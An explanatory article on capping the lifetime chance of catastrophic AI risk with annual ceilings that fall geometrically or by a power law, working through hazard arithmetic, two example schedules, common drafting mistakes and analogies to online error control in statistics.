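# Geometric and power-law schedules for declining AI risk ceilings with the same lifetime total

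## What a declining risk ceiling is, and why a finite total requires one

A declining risk ceiling is a rule for limiting the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe that humanity could not undo, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. The rule sets an *annual ceiling*, written c_t, which is the largest hazard permitted in year t. This ceiling falls over time so that the ceilings for all future years add up to a fixed *lifetime total*, written H. In the running example, H is 0.01, which corresponds to about a 1 percent chance that the catastrophe ever happens.

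This kind of risk accumulates, which is why the years are added up. A society that gets through one year with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster faces the same chance the next year, and the year after that. A limit on each year's risk that looks strict can still permit a great deal of risk in the long run.

### Hazard, cumulative hazard and probability

Hazard is the rate at which catastrophe occurs, per year or per month, given that it has not happened yet. The hazards for successive periods add up to the cumulative hazard. Probabilities cannot be added this way, since two years with a 60 percent risk each would total 120 percent. If the cumulative hazard over a stretch of time is H, the probability of catastrophe in that time is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. This is because the chance of surviving a very short interval is one minus the hazard times the length of the interval, and multiplying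 the chances for all the intervals gives e^(−H), the chance of surviving the whole period.

The economist Li Gan (2026) gives an example in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A hazard of 0.01 a month, held for a year, adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Conversely, a probability P corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − P), so a 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. The two measures are nearly equal when small, so a lifetime total of 0.01 means a probability of 0.995 percent. The gap widens as the cumulative hazard grows, with a value of 1 giving 63 percent and a value of 3 giving 95 percent.

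Gan also distinguishes two sources of hazard, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in operation, and it builds up for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take. A pause in development therefore stops the step hazard while the pause lasts, but the state hazard continues, so a pause alone does not bring the yearly risk to zero.

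### What a constant ceiling permits

Suppose the ceiling is the same number c every year and the actual risk equals the ceiling. After T years the cumulative hazard is c × T. This grows without limit however small c is, so the probability of catastrophe approaches 100 percent. The table gives that probability for three constant ceilings.

| Constant annual ceiling | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 100,000 years |
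|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Making the ceiling ten times stricter buys ten times as long before the same probability arrives. It never changes where the row ends up.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the same point in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, using probabilities instead of hazards. If each period carries a risk r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N periods is 1 − (1 − r)^N, which for large N is close to one for almost any value of r. Thorstad applies the formula to a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep its risk below two in a million per century.

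Complying with a constant ceiling guarantees nothing about the long run, because the ceiling permits a path on which catastrophe is nearly certain. Catastrophe may still never happen, since actual risk may fall far below the ceiling for reasons unrelated to the rule.

### A monthly cap for a limited period

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas for domestic regulation. It proposes a constant risk ceiling that is meant to be temporary. Under its example rule, each company must incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. Third-party assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company complied.

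The paper derives the 1 percent from a worked example and stresses how uncertain the inputs are. The example assumes that at full speed it takes 1.5 years to get from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It also assumes that racing through this "takeoff" carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that risk assessment and caps could reduce that to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the paper puts the average at roughly 1 percent a month.

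The arithmetic holds if takeoff still lasts 18 months. A 40 percent probability is a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, so the average hazard is 0.51 divided by 54, or 0.0095 per company per month. But a regime that works by slowing companies down would presumably lengthen takeoff. If takeoff lasted 30 months, the same 40 percent would allow an average of only 0.0057 per company per month. However, the AI Futures Project notes that the early months of takeoff may be safer than the later ones, so the maximum for any single month would be above the average.

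If the cap were permanent, three companies at 0.01 a month each would produce a combined hazard of 0.36 a year, which accumulates to an 83 percent chance of catastrophe in five years and 97 percent in ten. Nobody proposes keeping the cap that long. The authors expect domestic slowing to gain at most a year or so, because they estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, and they would tighten or relax the threshold according to what China did. They concede that 1 percent is "enormously high" beside the limit that US aviation regulators place on catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight-hour, but argue that even 1 percent might be extremely hard to achieve while AI is changing so fast.

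Even within a limited period, a monthly cap only loosely limits the final probability of catastrophe, as Gan points out. Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments and sets a ceiling of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, about 1.6 percent each. Development may take at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus a year of permitted delay. A lab that stayed at the ceiling throughout would reach a 77.2 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly worse than the 75 percent the scenario assumes with no rule. This is partly because of the delay. Eighteen months at the same ceiling would give 59 percent, so the extra year raises the probability the cap permits, even if the lab uses the time to become safer.

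The risk in Gan's simulations is much lower. It is 8 percent under a policy that devotes a year to safety research before development resumes, on the least favorable assumption the policy can tolerate. The hazard under that policy reaches the ceiling only at the very end. The 77.2 percent therefore shows how little the cap guarantees and should not be read as a forecast. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly. For example, a budget of 0.083 would guarantee a probability of no more than 8 percent, however the hazard was spread across months. A lab might not be able to stay within such a budget, since it would still have to build up enough safety knowledge in the time available.

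### Survival requires a finite sum

Gan's budget covers a period of months. Over an unlimited future, the corresponding requirement is that the cumulative hazard be finite. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) plot the hazard as a curve over time and call the area under the curve cumulative risk. The probability of never suffering a catastrophe is e raised to the power of minus that area, so it is above zero if the area is finite and zero if the area is infinite, however slowly the area grows.

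A finite total rules out any permanent floor above zero under the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if technology stopped where it is, the present hazard would persist forever and long-run survival would be impossible. In their model, hazard depends on the general level of technology, and they acknowledge that speeding up or delaying particular technologies could have different effects. Their argument therefore doesn't settle whether to slow AI development, but it does mean that a slowdown helps in the long run only if it eventually leads to falling hazard.

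The total covers risks that humans create. Natural catastrophes pose a separate risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner put below one in 870,000 per year based on earlier research, and no schedule for AI can remove it. A lifetime total for AI risk limits the chance that AI ends humanity, but something else may still end it later.

The philosopher Toby Ord had already described the goal in *The Precipice* (2020), under the name "existential security", as a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. He means that the total risk across all future time must stay low, so a low but constant risk would not qualify. Ord treats risk as a non-renewable resource that humanity must ration over its whole future. At a constant 1 percent per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on,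 the hazards would add up to about 0.1, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be about e^(−0.1), or 90.5 percent. A declining ceiling for AI applies the same reasoning to a single source of risk and a much shorter period.

A very low constant ceiling keeps the cumulative hazard within the lifetime total only until a date that someone has to choose. With H = 0.01 and a horizon of one century, a ceiling of H/100, or 0.0001 a year, uses up exactly the lifetime total by year 100. If the ceiling then stays where it is, the cumulative hazard reaches 0.02 after two centuries and 0.1 after ten. If it drops to zero instead, the rule becomes an awkward declining schedule, level for a hundred years and zero from then on.

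A longer horizon postpones the cliff but lowers the hazard allowed each year. Spread evenly over a billion years, a total of 0.01 allows a hazard of one in a hundred billion per year. It is hard to imagine a developer demonstrating compliance with that limit, and the even spread reserves almost the whole allowance for a remote future in which it may not be needed. If a declining schedule grants a tenth of the same lifetime total in the first year, it permits a hazard of 0.001 in that year, a hundred million times as much.

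Thorstad has a deeper objection to lifetime totals. Some arguments for the enormous value of reducing existential risk rely on a change in cumulative risk that looks tiny but requires a vast change in risk per century. Thorstad adds that people alive now can affect the risk of their own century far more predictably than that of distant ones, so discussion should concentrate on risk per period. This advice is partly right for designing a ceiling, because regulators can enforce only the current year's limit, which is a per-period quantity. But if they choose that limit without regard to the sum, they return to the constant ceiling. The objection still applies to distant years, since the ceilings for the year 2200 bind people who never agreed to them, and nobody today can make those people comply.

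The ceiling must fall towards zero for the total to be finite, but the total can still be infinite if it does, as an example in Trammell and Aschenbrenner shows. After t years, better safety tools have multiplied the hazard by (1 + t)^(−2) and advancing technology has multiplied it by (1 + t)^k. The sum is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is 1 or more, including the borderline case k = 1, in which the hazard falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t). If k is 1.5 and the hazard starts at 0.001 a year, it falls to a tenth of its starting value after 99 years and to a thousandth after about a million. Yet the cumulative hazard is 0.018 after a century, 0.2 after ten thousand years and 2.0 after a million, by which time the probability of catastrophe has reached 86 percent.

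Whether the total is finite therefore depends on how fast the ceiling declines. Two kinds of schedule can keep it finite. A geometric schedule cuts the ceiling by the same percentage every year. A power-law schedule cuts it by a large percentage at first and by smaller percentages later, and its total is finite as long as the ceiling declines faster than in the borderline case.

### How far current practice is from a numerical ceiling

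Other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. Besides the aviation figure, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and don't specify how likely the harm is.

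Many developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is how much risk it adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each model adds little risk but the baseline keeps rising. A fixed lifetime total would guard against this because it doesn't depend on the risk of competitors' models.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, collects the numbers that several companies use to define how severe a harm must be to count under their frameworks. One of Anthropic's frameworks refers to more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and xAI sets its at more than 100 deaths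 or over a billion dollars. None of the frameworks in the comparison states what probability of such an event the company would accept, and four of the nine companies have published no framework of their own. The Future of Life Institute advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta similar advice.

These definitions also cover a different kind of event than a lifetime total does. An accident that kills 60 people is terrible, but another could happen the following year, so a regulator would want to limit how often such accidents occur. A 1 percent chance of ever having one would be a very different standard from a 1 percent chance of losing control for good, so a company would need a separate tolerance for each.

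*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a more detailed review, reached much the same result. It scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, at 22 percent, and no company expressed its tolerance as a product of severity and probability. In the version reviewed, Google DeepMind expressly declined to attach risk acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A lifetime ceiling would matter most for that risk. The scores reflect only written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice.

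AI companies face some pressure to state acceptable risk in numbers. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk, with safety margins. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends stating a tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time, for example less than an X percent chance of Y million dollars of damage per year. A company that followed this advice would have an annual ceiling, but unless X fell from year to year, that ceiling would have all the problems of a constant one.

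Declining schedules remain a design idea. No company or regulator is known to have adopted one, though some may have. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, contains a related idea. It gives an AI system a total risk budget and divides it among datasets, hardware and models. This budget applies at a given moment and does not limit the risk that accumulates from year to year.

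## Building a geometric schedule

A geometric schedule multiplies the ceiling by the same number q every year, where q lies between 0 and 1. If c_1 is the ceiling for the first year, the ceiling for year t is c_t = c_1 × q^(t−1). With q = 0.9, each ceiling is 10 percent lower than the one before it.

Building a geometric schedule requires choosing the lifetime total H and either the first-year ceiling or the halving time, which is the number of years the ceiling takes to fall by half. These two values determine the rest of the schedule.

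### From the lifetime total to the yearly cut

H comes first because it is the risk of catastrophe people are willing to accept over all time, which can't be calculated from a formula.

The ceilings then have to add up to H. To find their sum, write it out and multiply it by q:

H = c_1 + c_1q + c_1q² + c_1q³ + …

qH = c_1q + c_1q² + c_1q³ + …

Every term in the second line also appears in the first, so subtracting it leaves H − qH = c_1, which gives H = c_1/(1 − q). The sum is finite because q is below 1. The first n ceilings add up to H(1 − q^n), and q^n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

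The formula can be rearranged to 1 − q = c_1/H, which means that the yearly percentage cut, 1 − q, equals the first year's share of the lifetime total. Once H is fixed, choosing either c_1 or q therefore determines the other. If year 1 gets 10 percent of the total, the ceiling has to fall by 10 percent every year after that, and if year 1 gets 30 percent, it has to fall by 30 percent.

This means the hazard in the first year determines how fast the ceiling must fall in every later year. Suppose H is 0.01 and developers cannot get the hazard below 0.005 in year 1. That year would use half the total, so the ceiling would have to halve every year from then on. If they cannot get below 0.01, no geometric schedule fits, and the options are to accept a larger H or to postpone whatever creates the hazard. This could happen, since a single company that stayed at the AI Futures Project's example cap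 of 1 percent for one month would use up the entire 0.01.

In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) considers what it would take for something, such as a civilization or the data on a hard drive, to last forever. If the yearly risk is multiplied each year by a constant b below 1, the sum over all future years equals the risk of 1/(1 − b) years at the first-year level. Eubanks calls this number the "years at risk". It is 2.5 for b = 0.6 and ten for b = 0.9, so a schedule that cuts its ceiling by 10 percent a year permits as much risk over all time as ten years at the opening ceiling.

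Toby Ord's example of a risk that falls by a tenth each century has the same shape as a geometric schedule, but it cuts the probability rather than the hazard. This makes very little difference. In the passage that *What is existential security* quotes, Ord multiplies the survival chances directly and gets 90.4598 percent, while cutting the hazard gives e^(−0.1), or 90.4837 percent. At the lower risks of the running example, the choice changes the total by less than 0.03 percent.

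### Choosing a halving time

Over long periods, a halving time is often easier to picture than a yearly cut. The ceiling halves every h years if q^h = 1/2, so h = ln 2/(−ln q) and q = 2^(−1/h). The table shows what five different halving times imply. The first-year share equals the yearly cut, and the ceilings in the third column assume H = 0.01.

| Halving time | Yearly cut and first-year share | First-year ceiling | Share of the total left after ten years |
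|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 0.0050 | 0.1% |
| 2 years | 29.3% | 0.0029 | 3.1% |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 0.0013 | 25% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 0.00067 | 50% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 0.00034 | 71% |

Every row of the table adds up to the same total risk of 0.01, but a short halving time allows most of it early and leaves almost nothing for later. With a halving time of one year, only about a thousandth of the total is left for everyone living after the first decade. A halving time of 20 years leaves most of the total for after the first decade, but developers have to meet a ceiling of 0.00034 immediately, about a fifteenth of what the one-year schedule allows them.

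H and the halving time can also be negotiated separately, because doubling H while keeping the halving time fixed doubles every ceiling without changing the rate of decline. People who disagree about how much risk is tolerable may still agree on how fast it should fall.

Halvings are both a convenient and a natural unit for AI risk. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion to the paper on risk ceilings, Gan measures safety knowledge by its effect on the logarithm of hazard, so each additional ln 2 (about 0.69) of knowledge halves all later hazard. If a lab adds the same amount of knowledge every month and its models stay equally capable, the hazard declines geometrically. In another companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research multiplies later hazard by about 0.36, which is equivalent to halving it about every eight months.

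Gan fitted that rate to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured it. The constant percentage is also an assumption. If people solve the easiest safety problems first, the same effort may remove a smaller percentage of the hazard each year, and it would then fall more slowly than a geometric ceiling.

Counting in halvings also makes it easy to calculate how long the ceiling will take to reach any target. In Gan's scenario, the hazard from operating the final model would be about 57 times the permitted ceiling if the lab had no safety knowledge, a gap of 5.8 halvings. A ceiling that halves every five years takes 29 years to fall by that factor, and one that halves every 20 years takes 117.

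### Schedule G worked through

Schedule G, the geometric example used from here on, allocates 10 percent of the lifetime total to year 1. With H = 0.01, the first-year ceiling is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or about a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe in that year. The ceiling must then fall by 10 percent each year, so q = 0.9. The ceilings sum to 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01, which matches H.

The halving time is ln 2/(−ln 0.9) = 0.693/0.105, or 6.6 years. The table follows the schedule through its first twenty years.

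| Year | Ceiling for the year | Allotted so far | Remaining budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001000 | 0.00100 | 0.00900 |
| 2 | 0.000900 | 0.00190 | 0.00810 |
| 3 | 0.000810 | 0.00271 | 0.00729 |
| 5 | 0.000656 | 0.00410 | 0.00590 |
| 7 | 0.000531 | 0.00522 | 0.00478 |
| 10 | 0.000387 | 0.00651 | 0.00349 |
| 20 | 0.000135 | 0.00878 | 0.00122 |

The last column is the remaining budget B_t, the part of the lifetime total not yet allotted after year t. It equals H × q^t, so, like the ceiling, it shrinks by 10 percent a year and halves every 6.6 years. Half the total has therefore been allotted partway through year 7. If the actual hazard equals the ceiling every year, the probability of catastrophe over the first ten years is 0.65 percent.

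### Each year takes the same fraction of what is left

Schedule G is self-similar, meaning that the ceilings remaining after any year are a scaled-down copy of the whole schedule. This is because c_(t+n) is always q^n times c_t. For example, the ceilings from year 11 onwards are 0.000349, 0.000314, 0.000282 and so on, which are the original ceilings multiplied by 0.9^10, or 0.349. The budget left for those years is also 0.349 times the original.

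Each year's ceiling is therefore the same fraction of the remaining budget. In schedule G, the ceiling is a tenth of 0.01 in year 1, a tenth of the remaining 0.009 in year 2, and a tenth of the remaining 0.00349 in year 11. A legislature could write the whole schedule in one sentence, setting each year's ceiling at one tenth of the part of the lifetime total not yet allotted. Officials applying it decades later would need to know the remaining budget and the fraction, but not when the schedule began.

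A geometric schedule is the only kind in which each year's ceiling is the same fraction of the remaining budget. If that fraction is f, the remaining budget is multiplied by 1 − f each year, and so are the ceilings, because they are a fixed fraction of it. In a power-law schedule, the fraction gets smaller over time.

Another way to express the same fact is through the years of cover, B_t/c_t, which is how many more years the current ceiling could be held before the remaining budget is gone. In a geometric schedule this is q/(1 − q) in every year. For schedule G it is always nine, whether the year is the first or the fiftieth, which becomes important when a year passes without the required cut. (Eubanks's figure of ten is larger by one because it includes the first year itself.)

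Because the schedule is self-similar, each generation can use the same share of the risk budget it inherits, but each inherits a smaller budget than the last. People in year 51 of schedule G would have about half a percent of the original budget to divide among themselves and everyone after them. Whether that is fair depends largely on how much easier it will be to keep AI safe by then.

### Common mistakes

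Schedule G has a halving time of 6.6 years. Half of its total risk is still to come after one halving time and a quarter after two, so neither point marks the end of the danger. The schedule has allotted 90 percent of its total after about 22 years and 99 percent after about 44, and it never reaches 100 percent. Anyone who names a date by which most of the permitted risk has passed should also state the percentage.

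Subtracting a fixed amount from the ceiling each year is different from cutting it by a fixed percentage, even if the first step is the same. Starting at 0.001 and subtracting 0.0001 every year gives 0.0009 in year 2, as in schedule G. But as the ceiling shrinks, the same subtraction becomes a larger percentage cut, reaching 50 percent in year 10, and the ceiling is zero in year 11. The ceilings add up to only 0.0055, leaving 45 percent of the lifetime total unused. Subtracting a nineteenth of the opening ceiling each year would use the full 0.01, but it would require zero risk permanently from year 20, a date determined only by the arithmetic.

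Drafters may also set the first-year ceiling and the halving time separately, perhaps because one committee asks what developers can achieve now and another asks how fast safety research can improve. Any two of the three quantities H, c_1 and h determine the third, so the resulting total may not match the limit. An opening ceiling of 0.001 with a halving time of ten years gives a total of 0.001/0.067 = 0.0149, which is 49 percent over the limit. A halving time of 20 years gives 0.029, nearly three times the limit, and a halving time of five years gives 0.0077, which is below the limit. Every individual ceiling in these schedules looks reasonable, so drafters can find the error only by checking the total.

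A subtler version of this mistake is to mix yearly steps with continuous decline. Gan considers a hazard that continues after development ends and falls smoothly as safety knowledge accumulates. Its total is the starting hazard divided by the decay rate, which at Gan's fitted rate of 0.086 a month comes to 11.6 months' worth of the starting hazard. The formula resembles c_1/(1 − q), but a continuous decay rate differs slightly from a yearly percentage cut. A 10 percent yearly cut corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.105, while a continuous rate of 0.10 lowers the ceiling by only 9.5 percent a year. If a drafter used the 0.10 rate with an opening ceiling of 0.001 held for the whole first year, the total would be 0.0105, about 5 percent above the intended 0.01.

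Mixing monthly and annual figures does far more damage. *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025), a statistics paper on predicting falls, stresses that a hazard is a rate. It therefore has to be multiplied by the time it lasts before it can be added to a total. Schedule G's opening ceiling of 0.001 a year averages 0.000083 a month. If someone copied 0.001 into a monthly rule, developers could use up the entire lifetime total in ten months without breaking the rule. The percentage cut must be converted too, because a 10 percent cut every month compounds to a 72 percent cut over a year. The monthly cut that matches schedule G is 1 − 0.9^(1/12), or 0.87 percent.

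The AI Futures Project compares its cap of one in a hundred per month with an aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so a hazard of 0.01 per month is about 0.000014 per hour, or roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit. Comparing the two figures without converting the units would wrongly put the ratio at ten million.

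## Building a power-law schedule

A power-law schedule divides a constant by a power of the year number:

c_t = K/(t + s)^p

The exponent p sets how steeply the ceiling falls in the long run. Once t is much larger than s, doubling t divides the ceiling by about 2^p, which is four when p is 2. A larger offset s makes the early cuts gentler, because the schedule starts as though it had already been running for s years before year 1. The drafter chooses the scale factor K last, so that the ceilings add up to the lifetime total H.

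A geometric schedule has a finite total whenever q is below 1. A power-law schedule has one only if p is above 1.

### Why the exponent must be above 1

The hyperbolic schedule has an exponent of exactly 1. With K = 1 and no offset, its ceilings are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. To see what they add up to, group them so that each group ends at a power of two:

1 + 1/2 + (1/3 + 1/4) + (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) + …

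The first bracket holds two terms of at least 1/4, so it sums to at least 1/2. The next holds four terms of at least 1/8, and the one after that holds eight terms of at least 1/16, so each of these also sums to at least 1/2. There are infinitely many such brackets, so the total eventually exceeds any number. A smaller K shrinks every bracket by the same factor, but the sum is still infinite. It also remains infinite with an offset, which only skips the first few terms.

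For exponents above 1, start each group at a power of two instead:

1 + (1/2^p + 1/3^p) + (1/4^p + 1/5^p + 1/6^p + 1/7^p) + …

Each group has twice as many terms as the one before, and its largest term is 1/2^p times the previous group's largest. The group sums are therefore at most 1, 2^(1−p), 2^(2(1−p)) and so on, which is a geometric series. Its ratio, 2^(1−p), is below 1 whenever p is above 1, so the total is finite and at most 1/(1 − 2^(1−p)). For p = 2 this bound is 2 and the actual sum is 1.645. For p = 1.1 the bound is 14.9 and the sum is 10.58.

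A power-law schedule behaves like a geometric schedule whose steps are doublings of elapsed time. With p = 2, each doubling receives about half as much risk as the previous one. With p = 1.1, each receives about 7 percent less, and with p = 1, every doubling receives the same amount.

### Why the first year needs an offset

Without an offset, the exponent p alone determines how much of the lifetime total goes to year 1. That share is 1 divided by the sum of 1/t^p over all years. The third and fourth columns of the table assume no offset, and the last column gives the offset that would bring the first-year share to 10 percent.

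| Exponent p | Sum of 1/t^p | First-year share | Left after 100 years | Offset for a 10% first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.202 | 83% | 0.004% | 18.0 |
| 2 | 1.645 | 61% | 0.6% | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.612 | 38% | 7.6% | 3.7 |
| 1.1 | 10.58 | 9.4% | 60% | none needed |

With H = 0.01 and p = 2, the schedule would permit a hazard of 0.0061 in the first year and 0.0015 in the second. Those two years would use up most of the lifetime allowance before safety research had a chance to reduce the risk.

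An exponent of 1.1 gives a moderate first year, but leaves about 60 percent of the total unallotted after a century. The remainder shrinks in proportion to t^(−0.1), so elapsed time must grow roughly a thousandfold to halve it. The steep cut in the second year is also a problem. With no offset, the second ceiling is 1/2^p of the first, and a finite total requires p > 1, so the ceiling must fall by more than half after one year. At p = 1.1 it falls by 53 percent.

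An offset solves both problems because it starts the schedule further along the curve, where it is flatter. For a first-year share x, the offset needed is approximately (p − 1)(1/x − 1/2) − 1. For example, p = 2 and x = 0.1 give an offset of about 8.5.

### Schedule P

Most power laws have no simple formula for their total, so a drafter needs a computer or a table of sums. Schedule P, the power-law example used from here on, avoids this by replacing the square (t + s)² with a product of two neighboring numbers. Its ceilings, as shares of H, have the form

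a/((t + a − 1)(t + a)) = a/(t + a − 1) − a/(t + a)

The shares are easy to add when written as differences. Year 1 contributes a/a − a/(a + 1), year 2 contributes a/(a + 1) − a/(a + 2), and so on. The second term of each year cancels the first term of the next (a telescoping sum), so the total after n years is 1 − a/(n + a). The unallotted part, a/(n + a), shrinks to zero as n grows, so the shares add up to exactly 1.

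The first-year share is 1/(a + 1). A 10 percent first year therefore requires a = 9, which gives schedule P:

c_t = 9H/((t + 8)(t + 9))

The product (t + 8)(t + 9) equals (t + 8.5)² − 0.25, so schedule P is almost exactly a power law with exponent 2 and offset 8.5. The two differ by 0.3 percent in year 1 and by less in each later year. The table shows schedule P with H = 0.01.

| Year | Ceiling for the year | Allotted so far | Remaining budget |
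|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001000 | 0.00100 | 0.00900 |
| 2 | 0.000818 | 0.00182 | 0.00818 |
| 3 | 0.000682 | 0.00250 | 0.00750 |
| 5 | 0.000495 | 0.00357 | 0.00643 |
| 9 | 0.000294 | 0.00500 | 0.00500 |
| 10 | 0.000263 | 0.00526 | 0.00474 |
| 20 | 0.000111 | 0.00690 | 0.00310 |

A legislature could also define each year's ceiling in schedule P as a fraction of the remaining budget: a tenth in year 1, an eleventh in year 2, a twelfth in year 3, and 1/(t + 9) in year t. Unlike under schedule G, officials would have to know which year of the schedule they were in.

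The same method works for other exponents if the drafter first chooses a formula for the remaining budget. The budget left after n years is H × (a/(n + a))^(p−1), and each year's ceiling is the amount by which the budget falls that year. The ceilings then add up to H and follow a power law with exponent p. For the first year's ceiling to be 10 percent of H, a must be 4.26 when p = 1.5 and 18.5 when p = 3.

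### When technology works against safety

A schedule's exponent describes the risk the rule permits. The actual hazard has its own exponent, and the earlier example by Trammell and Aschenbrenner shows how advancing technology can lower it.

In that example, from their December 2024 draft, a safety index multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^(−2) and technology multiplies it by (1 + t)^k. The hazard is therefore proportional to (1 + t)^(k−2), a power law with exponent 2 − k and offset 1. This exponent exceeds 1 exactly when k is below 1.

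If faster technology raises k from below 1 to above 1, the chance of long-run survival falls to zero. The hazard still falls every year as long as k is below 2, so people on the faster path would see the world getting steadily safer.

A finite total can still be too large. In this continuous-time example, the lifetime cumulative hazard for k below 1 is the starting hazard divided by (1 − k). If the starting hazard is 0.001 a year, the total is 0.002 for k = 0.5, 0.01 for k = 0.9 and 0.1 for k = 0.99, so only values of k up to 0.9 stay within the running example's lifetime total. Values slightly above 1 can look harmless for a long time. With k = 1.2, the cumulative hazard is 0.0076 after a century and reaches 0.01 after 242 years, but then keeps growing without limit.

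The example assumes a safety index that doesn't respond to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this extreme case to show a limit of their main argument, that faster progress tends to reduce long-run risk. At the other extreme, policymakers choose the level of safety in response to technology. They give up more consumption for safety as society becomes richer, so faster growth generally lowers cumulative risk.

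A permanent acceleration can even make an infinite total hazard finite. Suppose hazard depends only on the level of technology and falls hyperbolically when technology advances at a steady pace. If technology grew with the square of time, hazard would fall roughly as 1/t², which has a finite total. In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

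### How statisticians divide an error allowance

Statisticians often have to divide a fixed total over an unending series. A researcher who tests one hypothesis after another risks a false alarm each time, and may want to cap the chance of ever raising one at 5 percent. The standard solution is to give each test an allowance, with the allowances adding up to 0.05, because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed their sum. A declining ceiling schedule applies the same method to years instead of tests and catastrophes instead of false alarms.

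The allowance could halve with each test, as in a steep geometric schedule. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, point out that this keeps the total but makes later discoveries very unlikely. With a total of 0.05, the tenth test would receive about 0.00005, so a real effect would need very strong evidence to pass.

Power-law sequences leave more of the total for later than geometric ones do. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, analyze how the exponent affects the number of real effects a researcher can expect to find. If the tests never end, and real effects stay equally common and equally strong, a lower exponent is always better, as long as it stays above 1. If testing stops after a fixed number of tests, a very low exponent reserves too much allowance for tests that never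 happen. The best exponent is therefore higher, but it approaches 1 as the number of tests grows.

Tian and Ramdas also recommend sequences that decline even more slowly than any power law with a finite total, such as 1/(i × (log i)²), starting from i = 2. The logarithmic factor is just enough to make the sum finite. The remaining allowance halves only when the number of tests is squared. However, for a testing method that allows any dependence among results, *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) requires the total to stay finite even after each allowance is multiplied by the logarithm of its position. Every power law with an exponent above 1 meets that condition, but 1/(i × (log i)²) does not.

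Two widely used methods show why the best rate of decline depends on what the allowance is for. Both limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all claimed discoveries, and both replenish the allowance after a discovery. For the first, LORD, Javanmard and Montanari use a sequence proportional to log m/(m × e^(√(log m))), which gives the first test about 5 percent of the total and the first hundred together only about a fifth. The second, SAFFRON, uses up its allowance more slowly, because tests with promising results do not draw on it. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018), in *SAFFRON*, therefore choose power laws that allot more to the early tests. They add that no sequence is best in every case, because the right choice depends on how common and how strong the real effects are and when they occur. A lifetime total for catastrophe is not replenished in this way,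 because a year that ends safely does not return the risk people took in it.

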